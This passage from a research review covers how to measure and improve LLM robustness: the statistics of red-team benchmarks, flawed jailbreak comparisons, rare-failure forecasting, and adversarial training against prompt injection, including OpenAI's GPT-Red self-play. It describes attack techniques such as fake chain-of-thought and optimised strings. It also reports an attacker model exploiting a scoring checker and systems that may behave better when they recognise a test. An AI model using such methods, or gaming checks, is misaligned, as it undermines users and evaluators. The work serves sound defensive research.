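An upper bound doesn't tell a developer how likely the system is to be safe, because that also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. Kaur handles this by comparing two hypotheses. On one, the system fails at an unacceptable rate, p_u. On the other, it fails at an acceptable rate, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u because safety reports most often claim reductions of that size. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second:

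Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The developer multiplies the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

With 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77. A developer who started at even odds would still put the chance of the worse rate at about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.073 and that chance falls to about 7%. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, since a modest benchmark can reveal a lot about common failures.

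At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the safer hypothesis, because the worse system would fail about five times on average and the better one two or three times. The failure still proves that the flaw exists, but it doesn't establish how often it occurs. Kaur finds that for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when p_u is above about 1.3 in 1,000, and weaker evidence below that.

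Working backwards from Λ gives the number of prompts a clean result needs:

| Effect on the odds of the worse rate | p_u = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row applies depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, Kaur's decision rule requires the hundredfold cut.

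For any limit on test size there is a failure rate below which no clean result is strong enough. If N is the largest feasible number of prompts, τ the likelihood ratio the developer needs and r the ratio of p_s to p_u, that rate is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

If a test of 100,000 prompts only has to halve the odds, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms rarer than this, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

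Kaur chose the limit of 100,000, which isn't an obvious choice, since the public made more than four times as many attempts in the LLMail-Inject challenge. But raising the limit tenfold lowers p_min only tenfold, and a million prompts are useful only if they differ in ways that matter.

Angell and colleagues partly got around the limit by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then give each harmful answer less weight according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000. Kaur's limit doesn't apply here because the altered model fails far more often than the original. However, the method needs access to the model's weights, and it measures only how often given prompts lead to harm, so testers still have to find the prompts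 another way.

### Why a campaign counts as one trial

So far the tests have used fixed lists of prompts, but a skilled red team revises its attacks as it goes. Kaur extends the analysis to this case by replacing the two failure rates with q₁, the chance that a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

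Kaur's numbers here are illustrative, not measured. If a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to achieve the same reduction if each prompt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking an unsafe system and a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking an acceptable one. A campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones is much less useful, and five such campaigns that all fail are weaker evidence than one failed campaign of the first kind. If a campaign is equally likely to break unsafe and acceptable systems, its failure is no evidence at all. A test therefore has to succeed more often on unsafe systems than on acceptable ones to be informative, however high its attack success rate.

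All this assumes that a campaign is a single trial, however many messages it contains. An expert who sends the email assistant 100 messages, choosing each based on the last, brings the same ideas and blind spots to all of them. If she overlooks calendar invitations at first, she will probably still overlook them in her hundredth message. Counting her messages as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Kaur requires the red team to start a second trial with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

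A developer can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on a positive control, a system with a known flaw, though Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder because someone first has to decide what counts as acceptable, which is difficult if experts can eventually break nearly every system they are given.

### Where the assumptions fail

A test on a real email assistant shows how easily trials become dependent. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 a secret file and invited Hacker News readers to extract it by email. In three days, 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 6,000 attempts, still without a leak. For that total, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the leak rate per attempt.

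These attempts were far from independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Counting only the 1,600 senders from the first three days gives a bound of 0.19%, nearly four times as high, but that is still too low because every sender wrote to the same agent. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails as probable prompt injections. Around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An assistant that receives one malicious email among a week of ordinary ones would get no such warning. The agent also left many emails unanswered, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than someone sending 20 variations at once.

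Fixed lists have a milder form of the same problem, since their creators often write many prompts from one template. If prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Sampling several answers per prompt can also cause confusion. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 held-out prompts led to an answer judged harmful. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how often a prompt leads to at least one harmful answer in five, but not how often a single answer, which is what a user receives, is harmful.

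Kaur's calculations also need failure rates that nobody knows in advance. Published estimates are sparse, and Kaur calls the ones used in the analysis "defensible rather than authoritative". The main conclusion holds even if these estimates are quite inaccurate, because a test of a few hundred prompts is large enough to find failures near 1 in 100 but far too small for those near 1 in 10,000. The campaign analysis is less reliable because, if the system under test behaves better when it recognises a test and the positive control doesn't, the developer will overestimate q₁ and therefore the value of a clean result.

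Unrepresentative prompts are the most serious problem because adding more data from the same source cannot make the sample representative. If a million malicious emails all fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is tiny for emails, but it does not apply to calendar invitations.

Simply rewording a request can greatly change its chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. One question, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The most effective of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance.

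Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which their designers never intended them to do. We don't know whether they represent real attacks because, as far as Kaur knows, nobody has published a large collection of real attacks.

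### When success rates can be compared

Developers often use success rates to claim that a new version is safer than the old one, or safer than a competitor's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons mean little. They consider a comparison meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the measurements are accurate enough to estimate them.

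One study they examine failed the first condition. Its researchers reported that their jailbreak, which varies the settings for how the model samples its words, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, an attack that optimises a string of tokens. But they gave their own method 392 answers per request (eight from each of 49 settings) and had a scoring model pick the most harmful, while GCG got only one answer. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

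Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, and a single try succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings. They also sent Llama 2 7B harmful requests with no jailbreak and sampled 50 highly random answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer succeeded. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on that model, the best had reached 88% and many had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should first show that it beats asking the same question 50 times.

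*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts work, whereas the usual rule requires only one to work. For an attack that works half the time, ten attempts give a success rate of 99.9% under the usual rule and 0.1% under the stricter one. Even under a single rule, the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

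The second condition can fail because of the prompts. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A model gets a bad safety score for helpfully answering such questions.

The judge can also favour one system over another. If the true success rate is a, the expected measured rate is

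(share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − a)

A judge that is equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems can still make one look worse. Suppose attacks succeed exactly half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each type of attack. They cite a case in which judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful.

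A developer who compares a model before and after adversarial training should watch for the same problem, because training often changes how a model refuses. The test also needs to be large. Kaur calculates that reliably detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each version. A test using AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect a real improvement of that size less than a quarter of the time.

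### Forecasting rare failures

Some failed attacks come much closer to succeeding than others, but a pass-or-fail score discards this information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict model failures that a small test would probably miss. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values.

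1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small sample, say 1,000 queries.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of their rarity, where the top 1% of queries have a rarity of 100 and the top 0.1% have a rarity of 1,000.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

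A straight line here means that, when p is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The small test would almost certainly find no failures, but the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

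Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some misses were very large, since the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

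Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores every other wording of the same instructions. A smaller test used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer instead of the chance of a fixed sentence. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the set at random, so different wordings of the same request probably ended up on both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond new wordings of the same requests.

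Both methods assume that future queries will come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where this assumption fails, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. A new technique breaks the assumption completely. Suppose the developer of the email assistant measures 1,000 versions of the fake IT email and extrapolates to forecast how dangerous the best of 100,000 would be. If none of the 1,000 emails imitates the assistant's own reasoning, the forecast will be the same whether that technique fools the assistant every time or never.

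## Controlled experiments with attacks held out of training

Researchers can't test a model on attacks that nobody has invented yet, but they can approximate such a test by keeping some known attacks out of training. They sort attacks into families, train a model on some families, and test it on the others, both before and after this training. For example, the email assistant's developer might train on emails that pose as the IT department and test on emails that imitate the assistant's own notes.

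The comparison with the untreated model matters because models differ so much before adversarial training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran five families of prompt injection against two small, undefended open models. The attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 13.5% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. An attack success rate of 13% after adversarial training would be a large improvement for the first model and almost none for the second.

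Ideally, a controlled experiment also includes a third model, trained to refuse harmful requests but never shown an attack. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, refusal training alone accounted for most of the fall in attack success. Without the third model, they would have credited that fall to adversarial training.

### Early experiments

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a filter had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers trained a first filter on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then added attacks in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote examples by hand that got past the filter. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased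 those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

Tool-assisted attacks were held out of training for the filters trained only on the first two rounds. Contractors using the tool still took longer to beat each successive filter, so the earlier training helped somewhat against attacks it had not included. The final filter was also trained on tool-assisted attacks. Contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a successful attack against it with the tool, up from 13 for the original filter, and 44 minutes without the tool, up from 20. The tool-assisted attacks differed little from the earlier ones, since the tool mainly changed the wording and the goal stayed the same.

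A test on ordinary stories would not have shown the improvement, because every filter missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. Attacks that beat the final filter also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had left old weaknesses in place rather than created new ones. When the researchers attacked the filters themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched in different ways. The 26-minute figure therefore measures how well the filter resisted those contractors, and other attackers might do better.

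In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a larger difference between training and test attacks. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with their R2D2 method, which uses only GCG's optimised strings. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The trained model also resisted every attack they tried better than Zephyr 7B, which starts from the same base model but has no adversarial training. Its advantage over Zephyr was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, especially PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until it works.

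Training on one attack technique gave some protection against others, but less against techniques that differed more from it. Part of that protection may have come from learning to refuse, since R2D2 also trains the model to give a fixed refusal and the comparison included no model trained only to refuse. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks.

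### SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

Training against prompt injection should teach the model to carry on with the user's task instead of refusing. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) builds its training examples automatically from a public collection of instructions and answers.

1. Take an instruction that comes with some data, such as a request to write a program and a description of what the program should do.
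2. Append an unrelated instruction from the collection to the data, such as a question about dinosaurs.
3. Label the answer to the user's instruction as preferred (y₊) and the answer to the planted one as rejected (y₋).
4. Train the model to favour the preferred answer by minimising

−log σ( β log [p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here x is the whole input, p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the original model. An earlier defence, StruQ, only made the preferred answer more likely. That does little to make the rejected answer less likely, because the added probability can come from many other possible answers.

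In 90% of the training examples, the planted instruction followed the data directly. In the rest, a forged reply came before the instruction to make the user's task appear finished. The held-out attacks included demands to ignore earlier instructions and three kinds of optimised string. Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, the most successful optimised attack worked 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Chen and colleagues took these results as evidence of protection against "unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

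However, the training and test attacks both put the planted instruction at the end of the data. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, they found that the model had learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction is often the user's request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for jobs such as banking and travel, no injection succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

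Meta-SecAlign modifies SecAlign by placing half of the plain injections before the data and having the original model write both the preferred and the rejected answers. The trained model completed 84.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and injections succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% for the original, undefended model. This is a broader test than SecAlign's because the training examples contained no agent tasks. The trained model also resisted injections in the middle of news articles, a position absent from the training examples. Those attacks succeeded 52.9% of the time on the original model and never on the trained one.

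The choice of training answers mattered as much as the choice of attacks. Injections on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, succeeded 0.5% of the time when the model was trained on its own answers and 28.5% of the time when it was trained on GPT-5's answers to the same attacks. A poor result on held-out attacks may therefore be due to the training answers rather than to an overly narrow set of training attacks.

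Meta-SecAlign did much worse against attacks that were both absent from its training and optimized against the finished model. One such attack, GCG, succeeded 47.1% of the time on the 70B version, compared with 98.1% before training. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection remains unsolved, and later adaptive attacks have beaten the model. Replayed LLMail-Inject attacks also succeeded far more often against it than attacks from the standard benchmarks did, so the held-out families in those benchmarks are evidently easier to resist than attacks written by a few hundred motivated people.

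A successor, *SecPO* (2026), searches for training attacks instead of using a fixed set. An attacker model generates several versions of each injection, a judge scores how well each one works on the current version of the model, and training uses the best. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

### Do new jailbreaks reuse old skills?

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new attacks are mostly old tricks in new combinations. If they are right, training on past attacks is much more useful than it would otherwise be. They studied jailbreaks from 32 papers that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024.

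1. Extract skills. An automated pipeline compares a plain harmful request with its jailbreak version and names the skills that turned one into the other. Inventing an academic reason for asking is one such skill, and two quite different published attacks both use it. The 32 papers yielded 16,901 skills.
2. Compress them. Many skills are near-duplicates, so the pipeline searches for a small set of primitives that can represent the rest. It ends up with about 397, and a language model writes a description of each.
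3. Reconstruct later attacks. The pipeline expresses each skill from a later attack as a weighted mixture of a few primitives, and a score records how well they explain it.

He and colleagues, who reuse this method for prompt injection, write the compression step as

minimise over V and A: ½‖X − VA‖² + α Σ|A|

Each column of X is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of one skill's description. The columns of V are the primitives, and the entries of A give the amount of each primitive in each skill. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises using many primitives, so that most entries of A are zero.

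Dabas et al. built the dictionary from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024 and tested it on later ones. On average, five to seven of its primitives were enough to reconstruct an unseen skill. As they added more of the earlier attacks, the explanation score rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. The scale runs from 1 to 5, as in He et al., who use the same scoring rubric.

The dictionary also supplies training data. Adversarial skill compositional training (ASCoT) rewrites harmful requests using combinations of primitives and trains the model to handle them safely. It made Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B more robust to unseen jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones, without a sharp rise in over-refusal. The trained model did better than OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on most attack families. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding data alone did not, and combining more skills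 per example helped against complicated attacks.

This is good evidence about the jailbreaks that researchers published in those two years. It is weaker evidence about future attacks, for several reasons.

Explaining an attack afterwards is much easier than preparing for it. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397. Even if every future jailbreak is one of these combinations, a developer can train on only a tiny fraction of them and has to hope that the model learns to handle the rest. ASCoT's results suggest that models partly do. The score also depends on how broadly the primitives are described, since a primitive as general as "deceptive framing" could be used to explain almost any attack.

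Dabas and colleagues see the plateau as a sign that novelty is running out. But if the dictionary were close to complete, the score should approach 5, unless the judge rarely gives full marks. A plateau at 4.4 could equally mean that some part of each new attack is missing from the earlier ones, and that collecting more attacks no longer helps.

The test period also covered only the three and a half months after the cut-off, and the creators of the later attacks were mostly researchers who read one another's papers and attacked similar chatbots. Systems have since changed, and new abilities give attackers new things to imitate. Fake chain-of-thought, for example, would have made little sense against a model that does not reason in writing before it answers. Once developers train on recombinations of old skills, attackers also have more reason to look for attacks that use different skills.

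The inference therefore seems sound for next month's attacks on a familiar kind of chatbot. It would be a mistake to extend it to a new kind of system, or to an attacker who has spent weeks probing a model trained this way.

### Failures without any trick

Some requests get past safety training without adversarial techniques. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, started from harmful questions that well-trained models refuse. A model without safety training wrote up to 100 answers to each question, and GPT-4o then wrote ten questions that would fit each answer. These variants were ordinary questions on the same subject. Nobody told GPT-4o to evade anything or optimised its questions against the target. The method succeeded on 82% of the original questions for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-3.5. These rates are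 not comparable with single-attempt rates because each original question had up to 1,000 variants.

Past-tense and translated requests are simpler examples of the same problem. Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training, which tries to fill such gaps before searching for attacks. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of only continuing from the end. The model can therefore take a harmful answer and write prompts that might have led to it.

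1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the diffusion model writes 1,000 prompts that fit a harmful answer.
2. A judge scores how harmfully the target model responds to each prompt, and the trainer keeps the 16 most effective.
3. The trainer applies continuous adversarial training to these 1,600 prompts.

A theorem supports the approach. It assumes that the loss never exceeds M, and that the prompts the diffusion model generates for a harmful answer differ from the real ones by at most ε on average (in total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of prompts). The average loss on generated prompts is then within 2Mε of the average loss on real ones. If the loss is 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, an ε of 0.1 keeps the two success rates within 20 percentage points of each other. However, nobody can measure ε for prompts that people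 have yet to write. The theorem also bounds only the difference in average loss, so it doesn't rule out the worst-case prompts that an attacker looks for.

More variety in the training prompts helped. As the number of generated prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion model's attacks on Llama 3 8B fell from 54% to 22%. But training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour gave less protection than training on the single most effective one.

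These attacks came from the same generator as the training prompts, so results on the other attacks are better evidence of generalisation. On Llama 3 8B, the new method did little better against those other attacks than continuous adversarial training alone. PAIR's success rate fell from 13% to 8%, but GCG's rose from 4% to 8%. The benefit was clearer on Qwen2.5 14B, where PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to zero and GCG's from 9% to 5%. The main comparison includes neither past-tense requests nor translations, so it doesn't show whether the method fixes the failures that motivated it.

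### When extra attacks do not help

Adding attacks to training can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on a set of fixed prompt injections plus new ones from an attacker model. The attacker was rewarded whenever an injection worked, so it kept repeating successful patterns, and most of its attacks clustered around two templates. After training on them, the success rate of attacks from one family not used in training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

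The rise amounts to about 21 extra successes in 420 test cases, which chance could explain. Over all five held-out families, the average attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But those five families include the two templates that the attacker had rediscovered, so the average includes attacks much like the ones in training. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks (49.5%, down from 61.9%), and an adaptive search still succeeded in 40% of cases.

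He and colleagues propose a defence called RETA, which changes both the attacks and what the model learns from them. The attacker earns an extra reward for variety, based on a dictionary like the one in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. If the dictionary explains a new injection with a score of s out of 5, the reward is

1 − (s − 1)/4

so an injection that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing and a wholly unfamiliar one earns 1. Every 50 training steps, the dictionary takes in successful attacks that it had explained poorly, which removes the reward for repeating them.

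The defender then learns to check each tool call before making it. It identifies any text that tries to redirect it and checks whether the call follows from the user's request alone. It earns rewards for making this check, finishing the user's task and not carrying out the attacker's. If the user asks the email assistant for a summary and the assistant is about to forward invoices, that call should fail the check however the malicious email is worded.

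The held-out attack families succeeded 2.9% of the time against Qwen3-4B trained with RETA. Six adaptive attacks succeeded in 7 of 240 attempts, compared with 30 of 240 against a version trained with Meta-SecAlign. However, under those adaptive attacks, the RETA version completed 55.8% of the users' tasks, while the Meta-SecAlign version completed 69.2%. The tests used different tasks and tools from the training, as well as new attack techniques.

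The check on the user's task probably contributed more than the variety reward. Adding this check to the original, narrow training cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. In a separate comparison over five phases of training, the success rate for one held-out family of attacks ended at 20% with the variety reward and 25% without it. The two runs started from very different levels, so the final gap alone is weak evidence of the reward's effect.

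Checking the user's request does not always settle what the assistant should do. If the user asks it to do whatever an email from Anna requests, the right action depends on text from outside. He et al. found that the model sometimes rejected information it needed for the user's task. At other times it correctly identified an injected instruction as untrustworthy but followed it anyway.

### How unseen the attacks were

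The held-out attacks differed from the training attacks much more in some experiments than in others. The table gives the success rates of held-out attacks before and after training, where a study reports them.

| Study | Model | Training attacks | Held-out attacks | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Story filter | Handwritten examples, paraphrases | Tool-assisted rewrites | Mostly wording | Attacks took longer to find |
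| Mazeika and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GCG strings | PAIR, TAP and others | Technique | Smaller gains than against GCG |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Plain injections, forged replies | Optimised strings | Technique | 97% → 8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | The same, in varied positions | AgentDojo injections | Technique, task and goal | 14.7% → 1.9% |
| *Adversarial Déjà Vu* | Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr 7B | Combinations of known skills | Unseen jailbreak families | Mostly combination | Less harmful answers |
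| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Generated prompts, embedding shifts | PAIR | Technique | 30% → 8% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Varied injections from an attacker model | Five AgentDojo families | Technique and task | 33.3% → 2.9% |

In every case, the researchers already knew the attacks they held out of training. Those attacks could have influenced which method they chose or which version of a model they reported, even if nobody intended to cheat. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a defence that trains on simulated internal states and uses no jailbreak examples. In tests on three models, six well-known jailbreak families mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time, but anyone designing such a defence would have had those families in mind.

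An attack that a researcher leaves out of the final training may already have been used in an earlier stage, because developers can train new models on published jailbreaks, as Addepalli and colleagues point out. Testing the untreated model is a partial check on this, because an attack that it already resists leaves little room for improvement.

If a model fails a held-out test, that is direct evidence that its training did not carry over. Success is harder to interpret because these tests include so few attack families. Suppose a defence holds against all five families in a test and, generously, that these are a random sample of the families attackers will use in future. The zero-failure bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), so at 95% confidence, up to 45% of future families could still beat the defence. Testing each family on 420 cases instead of 40 would measure the defence's performance against those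 five more precisely, but the bound would remain 45%.

Splitting attacks into training and test sets by date, as Dabas and colleagues did, is closer to the real problem of defending against new attacks than splitting them by type. But the later attacks were already public when the researchers published their training method. A stricter test would be to freeze the model and then try it on attacks that other people publish over the following year.

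## Adversarial training of production models

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and the attacks used to train them came from a few templates or one modest attacker model. A company that trains a commercial model can train it on far more attacks and embed them in the kinds of tasks customers will give it.

Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

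### How the self-play works

OpenAI built most of the training scenarios by taking tasks it already used to teach its models useful work and letting an attacker change one part of each. A round with the email assistant as the defender goes as follows.

1. Choose an environment. The trainer picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defender models. Here, the user has asked for a summary of unread mail.
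2. Choose an insertion point and a goal. The attacker may rewrite one thing that the defender will read, such as the body of an email. Its goal might be to make the defender send a secret key to an outside server. It sees the user's latest message and the original email.
3. Let the attacker practise. It writes a draft and tries it on the defender through a tool, which can return a record of what the defender did, the probabilities of the defender's tokens and feedback from judge models. The attacker revises the draft until it is satisfied or runs out of time. The trainer discards these practice runs.
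4. Check the final attack. Programs and judge models reject it if, for example, it breaks the expected format or exceeds a length limit. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Run it. The trainer puts the malicious email in place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. Reward each side separately. The attacker earns a reward if the key goes out. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and writing the summary.
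7. Update both models by reinforcement learning, and start again.

Both sides can fail in the same round, for example if the defender ignores the malicious email but never writes the summary.

In the min-max formula, step 2 sets the allowed attacks, step 3 is the inner search, and step 7 is the outer update, although step 7 also improves the searcher. The practice in step 3 makes the search much more efficient. In a separate experiment, an attacker that revised its attack after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap was widest when both had many attempts.

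The attacker can write almost anything, and it often knows more about the defender's reactions than an outsider would. But it can change only a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, so the allowed attacks don't include one split between an email and a calendar invitation that the assistant fetches with different tools.

The attacker also learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one scenario, the system prompt banned Unicode symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. Any such reply failed the automatic check, so the attacker won without causing a meaningful failure. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often used ambiguous cases like this. Training a defender on too many of them would teach it the quirks of the checker. For jailbreaks, they also added a rule against attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask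 the defender to translate it.

In smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. Simple attempts to override the system prompt appeared early, but fake chain-of-thought, which imitates the model's own reasoning, emerged only later, so a much shorter run might have missed it.

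Wallace and colleagues also compared self-play with training against attackers that did not learn. Defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. This comparison is their clearest evidence that self-play itself helps, because it varied the attacker directly. But most of the attacks in those tests came from other trained attackers, which may have favoured the self-play defenders.

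### Why one defender was not enough

When Wallace and colleagues first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Reinforcement learning encourages this, because repeating a successful attack with small changes earns rewards more safely than trying something new. The attacker used by He and colleagues also kept returning to two templates, so they rewarded variety.

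OpenAI used more defenders instead. Suppose one defender trusts messages that look like its own notes, and another trusts anyone who claims to be an administrator. An attacker that can exploit only one of these weaknesses will keep losing to the other defender. It gets more reward if it first finds the current defender's weakness and then writes an attack that exploits it.

To check that this was happening, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to exploit different weaknesses in different models. But they don't report how varied the attacks were in the single-defender runs, so it is unclear how much the extra defenders helped.

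Continuing to train the defenders also mattered. When only the attacker trained, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others and was more likely to repeat itself.

Using a pool of defenders can widen the search for attacks only to a limited extent. GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's own models, and an attack that fails against all of them receives no reward. Training therefore gives it no incentive to keep trying that attack, even if the attack would work on a future model with new abilities.

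### GPT-Red against human attackers

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues recreated scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. They replaced the participants' attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against the same target, GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

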